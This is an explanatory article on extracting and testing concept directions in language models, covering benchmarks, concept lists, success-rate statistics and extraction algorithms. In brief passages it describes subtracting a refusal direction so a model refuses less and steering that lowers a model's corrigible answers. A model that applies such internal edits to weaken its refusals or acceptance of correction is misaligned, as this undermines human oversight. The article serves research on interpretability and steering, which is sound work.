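# Testing concept directions in language models at scale: extraction, steering, failure rates and statistics

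## Concept directions and why they are tested on many concepts

A concept direction is a list of numbers, computed from a language model's internal state, that researchers treat as representing a concept, such as cheerfulness, a fear of marriage or the habit of refusing dangerous requests. A concept here is any property of text or behaviour that one can name in words. In detection, researchers use the direction to measure how strongly a passage expresses the concept. In steering, they shift the model's internal state along the direction while it generates text, to try to make the text express the concept. Papers also call concept directions concept vectors, steering vectors or persona vectors.

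Both uses require access to the model's internals, so nearly all the published evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on methods of this kind and found that most experiments used models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. It is largely unknown whether the results carry over to much larger models.

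### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes two operations in each layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. Each operation adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector passed between layers is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software then chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

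An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. Each activation has 1,600 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2-XL (2019) and 5,376 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B with directions for 500 concepts.

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Most work on steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in that space, and that moving the point further along that direction strengthens the concept. This assumption probably does not hold for every concept. Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

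### The three formulas

The simplest way to compute a concept direction is difference in means. Researchers collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not, run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Other algorithms train a classifier on the activations or look for the axis along which they vary most, but they too yield a vector w, and the two uses of it stay the same. For detection, one takes the dot product of w with a new activation h, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

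score = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

A high score suggests that the concept is present. For steering, one adds a multiple of w to the activation while the model is running:

new h = h + αw

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the vector towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. The remaining layers process the altered vector as they would any other, and the change can affect the text only through them.

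### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two texts with the concept give the activations (3,1) and (5,1), whose mean is (4,1). Two texts without it give (1,1) and (1,3), whose mean is (1,2). The difference in means is (4,1) − (1,2) = (3,−1).

A new activation, (4,2), scores 4×3 + 2×(−1) = 10. The negative mean, (1,2), scores 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. The two positive examples score 8 and 14, and the two negative examples score 2 and 0. A threshold of 6 sorts all four correctly and classifies the new activation as positive.

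Steering adds the direction, multiplied by a strength, to an activation. At strength 1, the negative mean moves to (1,2) + (3,−1) = (4,1), which is the positive mean. But at a given strength every activation moves by the same step, so the positive example (5,1) lands on (8,0), well outside the range of the data. At strength 2, even the negative mean overshoots to (7,0). Something similar presumably happens in real models, where too large a strength ruins the text.

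Adding w at strength 1 raises the detection score of any activation by w · w, here 9 + 1 = 10, whatever w stands for. A higher score after steering is therefore not evidence that steering worked, so a person or a program has to examine the generated text.

The same strength can also mean very different interventions in different papers, because the size of the change depends on the length of the direction. The vector (3,−1) has length √10, or about 3.16. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a test of steering and detection on 500 concepts, scale every difference in means to length 1, so adding (3,−1) under their convention would take a strength of 3.16. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* leaves the directions at their natural length, which averages 4,664, and mostly uses a strength of 4.

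Real directions are also less clean than (3,−1), because the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of texts. A direction computed for "bridges" may therefore contain a good deal that is unrelated to bridges. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) computed differences in means for the same 500 concepts, using one shared set of concept-free answers for all concepts of a genre. Directions within a genre were very similar, with a median cosine of 0.73 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated words, the cosine between concepts averaged 0.032. The two papers also used different models and prompts, so the choice of comparison texts may not explain the whole gap.

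A direction that detects a concept may not steer the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found some that were present in the activations but on which steering had no effect. A direction can separate two groups of texts well but have little effect on which token comes next. Large evaluations therefore often test both detection and steering.

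### Early tests and their critics

The first demonstrations of steering by simple addition were small. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed each direction from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In their running example, adding a wedding direction at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. They also tried a short list of other topics, and all except art became more frequent.

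Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with a dataset of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once with the other letter, and the direction was the average difference in activations between the two versions. They extracted directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), and tested each on 50 questions not used in the extraction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and strength −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, strength 1 slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. With only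 seven behaviours, it is hard to tell whether this failure is a rare exception or whether steering would fail for about one concept in seven.

In 2024, Pres, Ruis and colleagues objected in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that the field relied on subjective demonstrations. They asked for tests that use open-ended text instead of multiple choice, consider the probabilities behind the sampled words, give scores that can be compared across behaviours, and compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Wu and colleagues later summed up the 2024 criticism as a complaint that existing benchmarks covered only a few methods at "merely toy scales", though the critics were more concerned with the kind of test than with its size.

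In one example from Pres and colleagues, a corrigibility direction made Llama 2 7B Chat choose the option authorising a change to its tone of speech. When the same question came without options, the steered model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In another example, the model was steered towards short-sightedness but recommended waiting a year for a better car, so the direction seemed to have failed. However, the word that began this answer and a word that would have begun an impatient one each had a probability of 0.39, which means another run might well have gone the other way. Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions work less well than earlier papers had reported, though their evidence covers only a few behaviours in one model.

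*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on variation between concepts. It criticises papers for introducing each new method with custom datasets, on which the method does well, and seldom testing it on datasets from other work. It also draws on *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), which found that the effect of steering varied greatly from one input to the next. Many behaviours in that study were hard to steer at every layer and strength tried, and some moved in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues advised researchers to look for cases where their methods fail.

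### Why a handful of successes is not enough

If concepts differ this much, the choice of concepts can determine whether a method appears to work. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts in five classes, holding the extraction algorithm fixed and varying only the token whose activations it used. When they used the token that closes the header of the assistant's turn, steering succeeded for about 10% of fears and 99% of moods. The method would therefore have looked nearly perfect in a test on moods alone and like a failure in a test on fears alone. When they used the token that opens the same header, steering succeeded for 74.5% of fears and 72.5% of moods, so the difference between the classes nearly disappeared. They saw a similar trend with difference in means.

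Even if researchers drew their concepts at random, a method could succeed on every concept in a small sample and still fail on many others. A method that works on 65% of all concepts would succeed on all seven concepts in a random sample about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), and on all three in a sample of three more than a quarter of the time.

Researchers pick concepts that matter to them or that worked in earlier papers, rather than sampling at random, and failures are less likely to be published. In the survey by Wehner and colleagues, successful experiments outnumber failed ones by 17 to 1 for truthfulness and by 16 to 0 for toxicity. They warn of survivorship bias, since neutral re-examinations often find weaknesses that the original papers did not show. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which used 58 concepts to test a tool for putting activations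 into words, excluded xylophones because that direction did not make the Qwen model talk about xylophones. The exclusion was sensible for testing the tool, but in a test of steering it would have left a failure out of the results.

With only three concepts, a researcher can also tune by hand, trying different layers, tokens and strengths for each concept until something works. Success then shows that a working direction exists, but gives little evidence of how often the procedure would find one without that tuning. Hand-tuning is impractical for 500 concepts, so the procedure has to be fixed.

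The same caution applies to failures. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that hundreds of concepts that looked impossible to steer became steerable once they changed the tokens and layers used for extraction. Choosing the token automatically at each layer raised the overall share of successfully steered concepts from 49.3% to 78.2%, and their full method reached about 95%. A failure to steer therefore usually shows only that the concept could not be steered with the method used. Tan and colleagues studied other behaviours with another test, so these results do not refute theirs.

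### The stages of a large evaluation

Large evaluations differ in their details, but most follow the same order.

1. Researchers draw up a list of concepts in words, ideally before they know which ones steer well. The list used by Davarmanesh and colleagues contains fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place.

2. For each concept they assemble training examples with and without it. To obtain a direction for the fear of marriage, Davarmanesh and colleagues start from 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage.

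3. An extraction procedure, the same for every concept, turns the resulting activations into a direction.

4. The direction then goes to work on new material, either classifying texts or steering the model as it answers fresh prompts. This is where the cost mounts up. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, ten instructions for each and 14 strengths, which makes 70,000 generated texts for a single steering method at a single layer.

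5. Each result receives a score. Detection is easy to mark, since the researchers know which texts contain the concept. For steered text they usually turn to a judge model, a second language model that grades the output. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) the judge gives three marks from 0 to 4, for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering strength comes from a separate validation set, so that the final test does not reward a lucky setting.

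6. Finally the scores become an aggregate. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* combines the three marks by their harmonic mean, which punishes a low mark far more than an ordinary average does: a fluent, relevant answer with no trace of the concept (4, 4 and 0) gets 0 instead of 2.67. Researchers then average over prompts and concepts, or report a success rate, which may be the share of concepts that pass or the share of concept and question pairs. An average alone can conceal a great deal. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering as effective on average but with effects that vary in size, and only results for individual concepts can reveal variation of that kind.

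## How the concepts are chosen

No catalogue of all concepts exists, so researchers make their own lists. Survey statisticians call the full list from which a sample is drawn a sampling frame. If the sample is random, researchers can generalize a result to the rest of the frame with a calculable margin of error. To generalize beyond the frame, they need a reason to think that the concepts outside it are like those inside. Most concept lists have no sampling frame, because a person or a language model wrote the entries without drawing them from a larger list.

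### Labels from sparse autoencoders

AxBench draws its concepts from a sampling frame, a list of descriptions written for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions have no names at first, so software typically collects passages in which a direction is strongly active, and a language model describes what the passages have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions, and in November 2024 Wu and colleagues copied its lists for SAEs of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had written most of the descriptions.

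Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in each of two models, so their Concept500 dataset consists of four lists of 500. Their larger dataset, Concept16K, has 15,582 labels for one layer of the small model and 16,000 for one layer of the large model. The large model's SAE dictionary has about 131,000 directions, but Wu and colleagues copied at most 16,000 of its labels.

In each list of 500 labels, 63% to 72% concern ordinary text, 21% to 28% concern code, and the rest concern mathematics. Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment", "layout attributes in a UI design context" and "biographical information about a person". Some labels are very broad. Almost any sentence would fit "statements about the nature and condition of entities", so a model may well express that concept without steering.

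Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards concepts visible in single tokens and miss more abstract ones. Few of their sample entries describe an attitude or character that would run through a whole answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* also objects that the labels describe SAE features instead of defining behaviours, and that they are not sorted by domain or specificity. This is a serious defect for anyone studying personas or opinions, but it matters less for the original purpose of comparing SAEs with other methods on concepts that supposedly have an SAE direction.

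In this comparison, a wrong label lowers only the SAE's score. The label is a guess about what the SAE direction represents, but it defines the concept for the other methods, because a language model writes their training texts from it. Wu and colleagues concede that the poor scores of SAEs partly reflect the quality of the labels. Each layer also has its own list of concepts, so a difference between the two models' scores may come from the concepts as well as the models.

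### Fears, places, personas, experts and moods

Davarmanesh and colleagues took their 512 concepts, training prompts and test from an earlier paper. The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, people who love a particular place, personas, academic experts and moods.

Nearly every entry describes a kind of speaker. A steered answer succeeds if it sounds like someone who is afraid of marriage, or who knows a certain academic field. The five classes have no place for features of style, such as brevity, or for program code, and none is devoted to political stances or to behaviours such as flattery and refusal. (Davarmanesh and colleagues do discuss refusal, but as a separate example.)

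The extraction procedure narrows the list further. It puts an instruction that activates the concept in front of the prompt, so the model must already be able to act out every concept on request. Success on such a list shows that a direction can replace an instruction. It provides little evidence about dispositions that a model has but would not display when asked, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

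### Words and phrases

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) uses concepts to train models to detect when someone has added a direction to their activations. Its list has 500 words and phrases in 21 categories. The largest categories are concrete nouns (40 entries, including apple, hammer and umbrella), verbs (35), adjectives (35) and words from European languages (35). Smaller categories include abstract concepts such as truth and courage (30), technical terms (30), animals (25), emotions (25), professions (20) and colours (12).

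A list like this is easy to extend because any word can be added, and it covers far more subjects than the five classes of speaker. However, only 5% of it concerns emotions, and no category covers stances or personality traits. Words from other languages make up 18%, or 90 entries. Some of these, such as the German *Katze* (cat) and *Haus* (house), may duplicate the meaning of English entries. Whether they count as separate concepts depends on whether the researcher is studying meanings or words.

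The 121 concepts reserved for testing are a different mix. Of these, 65 are words from 13 languages other than English, so foreign words make up more than half of the concepts counted in any overall rate. The rest include 15 abstract nouns, such as justice and betrayal, and 16 kinds of specialised text, such as chess notation and SQL queries.

### Levels of specificity

SteerEval, the benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, is much smaller, but its designers planned its structure in advance. It has three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), three levels in each domain and eight concepts at each level, which makes 72 concepts. The levels run from a general aim to an exact form of words:

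| Domain | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: the exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Present decisions as one's own choice | Use the word "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebrate emphatically | Use the word "hooray" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Restate a point at once in other words | Use "(i.e.," |

The scheme borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. The analogy is loose, since a word like "hooray" is not physical machinery. The levels are still useful because anyone can check whether an answer contains "hooray", but a judge and a reader may disagree about whether it is enthusiastic.

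A language model builds the list of concepts. Given the name of a domain, it writes a description that distinguishes the domain from neighbouring ones, then proposes concepts at all three levels. This makes it easy to add domains, and the benchmark includes a separate one for reasoning patterns. But the concepts are whatever the model generates for a domain, and nobody knows how well they represent it. The designers of SteerEval state that it also omits multi-turn conversations, tool use, long contexts and safety-critical domains.

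The designers note that level 1 concepts are common in natural text and level 3 concepts are rare, so the levels differ in frequency as well as specificity. If steering fails at level 3, we can't tell from this list whether the cause is the demand for exact wording or the rarity of the words. Adding common words to level 3, such as "however" or "because", would help separate the two causes.

### Did anyone remove the hard concepts?

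Removing failures from a list of concepts can raise the success rate substantially. Suppose a method steers 300 of 500 concepts, a rate of 60%. If the researchers then discard 100 of the failures as badly defined, the rate rises to 300 of 400, or 75%, with no change in the method. Some of those 100 concepts might really be badly defined, so researchers have to decide which concepts to exclude before anyone sees the results.

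None of these lists shows signs of such pruning, though the evidence varies. Wu and colleagues sample their labels and describe no step that removes difficult ones. To save computing time, they tested full fine-tuning, which retrains all of a model's parameters, on only the first 20 concepts, so its score is based on far fewer concepts than the other methods' scores.

With the token choice of the earlier paper, steering succeeded for 49.3% of the 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. This figure would have been much higher if someone had removed the concepts that failed on that model. The list also predates the method of Davarmanesh and colleagues, so they cannot have chosen the concepts to suit it.

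SteerEval filters its data for quality. Software checks the format of the generated data and cuts each set to the planned size, and then two annotators independently check the meaning and the labels. SteerEval keeps concepts on which steering hardly works; on Gemma 2 9B, difference in means scores below 0.1 out of 4 at level 3. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report how many words are in each category of their list and give examples from some categories, but they don't state a rule for choosing the words.

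All four lists are limited to concepts that have a short name and that a language model can write about or act out. This excludes anything that a model represents internally but people have no words for. SAEs could in principle supply such concepts, but AxBench uses only verbal descriptions of their directions.

### How the mix sets the headline rate

An overall success rate is a weighted average. If a list has several classes of concept, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and the method succeeds at rates r₁, r₂ and so on within them, then

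overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

A method's overall score depends on the mix of concepts tested, even when its success rate within each class stays the same. Suppose a method succeeds for 95% of moods and 55% of fields of expertise. On a list with equal numbers of each, it scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 55 = 75%. On a list with 20% moods and 80% fields of expertise, it scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 55 = 63%. With the proportions reversed, it scores 87%.

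The effect is just as large in published results. Davarmanesh and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.3%, with their five classes weighted equally. Without moods, which have a rate of 99%, the average would fall to 36.9%. With their automatic choice of token, which succeeds more evenly across the classes, it would fall only from 78.2% to 73.0%.

The mix of concept classes can reverse a comparison between extraction methods. Over all five classes, extraction from the token that opens the assistant's header beats extraction from the token that closes it, by 61.3% to 49.3%. When fears and places are left out and only personas, experts and moods remain, the closing token wins by 72.1% to 51.7%.

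SteerEval gives equal weight to its three levels, the third of which tests exact wording. On Gemma 2 9B, difference in means averages 1.98 out of 4 over the whole benchmark, but about 2.9 over the first two levels alone. Giving exact wording a third of the weight therefore lowers the method's average by almost a full point. That share is defensible because users do sometimes want exact wording, but a tenth would be equally defensible.

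The remedy is to publish the rate for each class along with the total, so that readers can recalculate the total using their own shares. Someone who wants to steer a chatbot's mood has little use for a total in which four fifths of the weight is on other classes. However, reweighting only works for classes on the list, and it assumes that the concepts within a class are reasonably alike.

### Near-duplicates

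The mix of concepts within a class can also be uneven. Suppose a list of 100 fears includes 40 fears of small animals, and the method succeeds for 90% of the animals and 50% of the other fears. The overall rate is 66%. If many of the animals are near-duplicates (wasps and hornets, mice and rats), a stricter list might keep only 10 of them. With the same success rates, the method would then succeed for 39 of 70 fears, or about 56%. The original rate is ten points higher only because it is easy to add similar animals to the list.

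Lists made from SAE labels have the same problem. Concept16K contains both "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". When Wu and colleagues mapped the directions their own method had learned, they found these two labels and three similar ones close together. Such entries will tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 concepts may provide less evidence than 500 independent ones would.

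Near-duplicates also cause trouble when researchers divide a list into training and test concepts. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained a single steering method on Concept16K and a later version of it, with no concept in both parts. But if one label about file errors is in the training part and a near-duplicate is in the test part, the method has in effect been trained on the test concept. Jafari and colleagues also used outside benchmarks, including one for personality and one for the language of the answer. Dividing a list by clusters of similar concepts would be a stricter test than dividing it by single labels.

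One can find the clusters by comparing the concepts' descriptions or by asking people which concepts they can tell apart. Merging concepts whose directions have a high cosine similarity can group unrelated ones, because directions computed with the same comparison texts can be similar even when the concepts are not.

### Concepts with and without an opposite

A stance usually has an opposite, such as opposing a policy rather than supporting it, but many moods have no clear opposite. The opposite of cheerful is gloomy, while nostalgic has no obvious opposite except the absence of nostalgia. A list that mixes stances and moods therefore treats different tasks as the same.

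One difference between stances and moods is how likely an unsteered model is to express them already. Asked about a disputed policy, it may already lean to one side, so steering towards that side requires a smaller change than steering towards the other. An unsteered answer about tax law is unlikely to be nostalgic. SteerEval shows that unsteered scores can vary widely, though it compares levels rather than stances and moods. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B scores 1.40 out of 4 for the presence of broad sentiment concepts and 0.00 for the exact words at level 3. A success rate means little for a concept that the model expresses anyway, unless the researchers subtract the unsteered rate.

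If a concept has an opposite, its direction can also be tested at negative strength, where a direction for supporting a policy should produce opposition to it. For nostalgia, negative strength should produce text without nostalgia, but ordinary answers already have none, so the test would almost always pass. SteerEval gives every concept a counterpart by pairing each answer that matches it with one that shows the opposite behaviour. This is natural for autonomy and dependency, but for "hooray" the counterpart is just an answer without the word.

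A list that includes opposites can also count the same direction twice. If it contains both support for a policy and opposition to it, and the texts for each side serve as the comparison texts for the other, difference in means gives the vectors w and −w, which differ only in sign. Steering could still work one way and fail the other, so both results are worth reporting, but they are not independent.

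### Which concepts a rate covers

Only the AxBench rates come from a definite population of concepts, the labels that Neuronpedia held in late 2024 for certain layers of two Gemma 2 models. This population is odd, partly because a different SAE or a better labelling model would have produced other labels. About a quarter of the labels concern code, and nothing suggests that the mix of labels matches what people would want to steer a model towards or away from.

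The 512 concepts were not drawn from a sampling frame, so their overall rate can't be generalized to concepts outside the list. The rates for individual classes are more useful. If steering works for 99% of about 100 moods, it will probably work for most other common moods under the same procedure, because a lucky choice of moods is hard to credit for such a high rate. An intermediate rate is a less reliable guide to the rest of its class, because it depends more on which concepts happened to be included.

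SteerEval is better suited to comparing levels than to estimating how many concepts one can steer. Each combination of domain and level has only eight concepts, so one concept changes its success rate by 12.5 percentage points. If each aim appears at all three levels, as in the published examples, the 72 concepts probably cover only 24 separate aims.

None of the four lists has a separate class for political or moral stances, and only SteerEval includes personality traits, with 24 entries. A high rate on moods or SAE labels is weak evidence about these concepts, so a researcher who wants a rate for them first has to write a list.

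## How a direction is built for each concept

Once the list of concepts is fixed, a program has to find example texts for every entry before an extraction algorithm can compute anything.

### Examples written by a language model

For AxBench, Wu and colleagues start with a pool of general questions, Python exercises and school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classifies each concept as text, code or mathematics. They then draw 72 requests of that kind from the pool, and GPT-4o mini answers each one in a way that brings in the concept, even if the answer becomes less coherent. The prompt discourages copying words from the concept's description.

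The 72 negative examples are Gemma 2's answers to ordinary requests that contain no instruction about any concept. Gemma 2 is also the model that the researchers plan to steer. All concepts share these negatives, so the training set for 500 concepts has only 36,216 texts. Of these, 36,000 are positives, which leaves 216 negatives. Separate negatives for each concept would bring the total to 72,000.

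At the time, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Each example cost under $0.00006, so the 144 examples for one concept cost about $0.008, or $4 for 500 concepts and about $130 for 16,000. Fewer examples may be enough. Wu and colleagues trained one of their methods on between 6 and 144 examples for each of ten concepts, and its performance levelled off beyond a certain number.

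GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and was told to use plain text, whereas Gemma 2 wrote the negatives and often uses headings and bullet points. A direction may therefore pick up plain formatting along with the concept. Wu and colleagues know that generated text has statistical quirks, and they include a simple word-counting classifier in their detection test to show how well such quirks alone can identify a concept. Near misses, such as a text about a river bank for a concept about banking, appear only in the detection test and not in the training set.

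### Examples made with a prefix

Davarmanesh and colleagues put a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of their 400 general statements, so they don't need a second model to write examples. Without having the model answer the resulting prompts, they record activations on the last few tokens, just before its reply would begin.

The same method works for behaviours. For refusal, the prompt is an instruction to refuse because the question is malicious, although the statement that follows is harmless like the others. Subtracting the resulting direction during generation should make the model refuse less.

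AxBench directions come from texts that already contain the concept, while prefix directions come from a prompt that calls for it. Besides introducing the concept, a prefix makes the prompt longer and gives the model a role to play. A direction for the fear of marriage may therefore include a component for role-play in general. Adding a neutral prefix to the other half of the prompts would help to remove that component.

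Researchers can also use text written by people. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) took sentences from the Wikipedia articles on the physicist Isaac Newton and the American footballer Cam Newton. Each prompt asked whether the sentence was about Isaac Newton, and the label was 1 for yes and 0 for no. For programming languages, they used half-finished translations of Python programs, some continuing in Python and some in JavaScript. The paper is an early version of the work that introduced the 512 concepts, which was published in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News. Human-written text avoids the quirks of model-written text, but researchers have to find a suitable source for each concept, which is hard when there are hundreds.

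### What goes into each algorithm

Difference in means needs only two averages. The other common algorithms differ in the data they use and in the vector they return:

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA), AxBench version | Activations on positive examples | Axis of greatest variation |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT), AxBench version | Activations on all examples, in random pairs | Axis of greatest variation among the differences |
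| Linear probe | Activations with labels 1 and 0 | Weights of a linear classifier |
| Recursive feature machine (RFM) | Activations with labels of any size | Direction to which a nonlinear predictor is most sensitive |
| Supervised steering vector (SSV) | Requests, with answers that contain the concept | Vector that makes those answers more probable |
| Rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1) | Example requests and answers | One vector trained for both detection and steering |
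| SAE feature | A published label, or labelled examples to search with | One vector for detection and another for steering |

### Axes of variation: PCA and LAT

PCA finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. Wu and colleagues subtract the mean positive activation, m, from each positive activation and look for the vector w of length 1 with the largest value of

Σ ((hᵢ − m) · w)²

Nothing in this formula refers to the concept. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, the positive activations were (3,1) and (5,1), which differ only in their first number, so PCA returns (1,0), whereas difference in means gave (3,−1). In real answers, the largest variation may well be between subjects or types of word, which are unrelated to the concept.

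Davarmanesh and colleagues instead apply PCA to the differences between randomly paired positive and negative activations. For example, pairing (3,1) with (1,1) and (5,1) with (1,3) gives the differences (2,0) and (4,−2). The main axis of these differences is about (1,−0.41), close to the difference-in-means direction of (1,−0.33).

This works only if the program skips the usual first step in PCA software, which is to subtract the mean difference. Subtracting it would leave (−1,1) and (1,−1), removing what the two pairs have in common. Reversing the sign of some differences at random, as Beaglehole and colleagues do, avoids the problem. If the second difference becomes (−4,2), subtracting the mean leaves (3,−1) and (−3,1), and PCA gives exactly the same axis as difference in means.

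LAT also applies PCA to differences, but scales each one to length 1 first:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / |hᵢ − hⱼ|

The scaling stops a few unusually distant pairs from dominating the result. AxBench draws its pairs at random from the positives and negatives combined, so about half of them contain two positive or two negative activations and provide no information about the concept.

The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, so PCA may return the direction for gloom when the researcher wants cheerfulness. Davarmanesh and colleagues compute the score h · w for every training example and reverse the direction w if the scores correlate negatively with the labels.

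### Classifiers: linear probes and recursive feature machines

A linear probe converts the score of an activation into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h · w))

Training adjusts w to minimise the following sum, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Linear regression is a similar method that minimises Σ (h · w − y)² plus a penalty on the length of w, and it allows y to be any number.

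A probe learns whatever most reliably separates the two groups, which need not be what turns one into the other. Beaglehole and colleagues found that a direction separating English from Chinese often made a model translate. There is no obvious reason why it should, since the scripts alone tell the two languages apart, and the researchers call the link between detection and steering an open question.

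They obtained their directions with a recursive feature machine, which trains a nonlinear predictor and then extracts a single direction from it. The RFM relies on a measure of similarity between two activations x and z:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

The matrix M has one row and one column for each dimension. It starts as the identity matrix, so the square root is initially the ordinary distance between x and z. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between activations grows, at a rate set by L. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

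1. Kernel ridge regression predicts the label of an activation x from its similarity to each training example: f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ). The coefficients are c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples and y contains their labels. The constant λ keeps the coefficients small, so that f does not follow every accident of the training data. With 400 examples, the program has to invert a 400 by 400 matrix, however many numbers each activation has.

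2. The average gradient outer product measures which changes in the activation alter the prediction. At each training example the program computes the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which points in the direction where the prediction rises fastest. It multiplies every entry of the gradient by every other entry and averages the resulting matrices: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. This new M replaces the old one in the similarity formula, and the next round begins.

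Suppose the gradients at two examples are (3,1) and (3,−1). Their outer products average to a matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because the formula takes a square root, a difference in the first dimension counts three times as much in the next round as an equal difference in the second. Over several rounds, the predictor gives less and less weight to dimensions that are unrelated to the label.

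After the last round (Beaglehole and colleagues use eight at each layer), the program computes the top eigenvector of M and uses it as the concept direction. The predictions change most, on average, along this direction, which is (1,0) in the example. A gradient and its opposite have the same outer product, so M doesn't determine the sign, and the program again sets it by correlation with the labels.

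The RFM can detect concepts that depend on several directions, and for some detection tasks Beaglehole and colleagues keep two or more eigenvectors. For steering they use only the top eigenvector at each layer, so steering ignores anything the predictor has learned along the others.

### Vectors trained on text: SSV and ReFT-r1

The algorithms so far never check what happens to the text when someone adds the vector. A supervised steering vector is trained on exactly that. The program adds w to the activation of every token at one layer, leaves the model's own parameters alone, and adjusts w step by step to maximise

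Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with h + w in place of h)

Here x is a request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of an answer that contains the concept. SSV requires no negative examples. Wu and colleagues let the length of w vary because they found SSV hard to use for steering when they fixed the length at 1. They scale the vectors from all their other algorithms to length 1.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one vector for both uses. Each token first gets a detection score a = max(0, h · w). The program averages the k highest scores in the text and moves every token by that average times w. Training then minimises

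−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

If a text has five tokens with scores 0, 4, 1, 6 and 0, and k is 2, the two highest scores average 5, so every activation moves by 5w. The remaining scores add up to 1, so the penalty is λ × 1. The sum is small only if w makes the example answers probable and gives high scores to few tokens. A vector that scored highly on every token would steer the model but detect the concept poorly.

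Both methods need many forward and backward passes through the model, and their results depend on settings such as the learning rate. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues chose these settings by detection performance on just ten concepts, which overlap with the 500 used for the test. This suits a probe but may have put SSV at a disadvantage, because SSV is not trained for detection. A low steering score for SSV is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it looks.

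### SAE features and directions without new examples

For a sparse autoencoder the direction exists before the concept does. Each entry in the dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector measures how active the entry is:

a = σ(h · w_enc + b)

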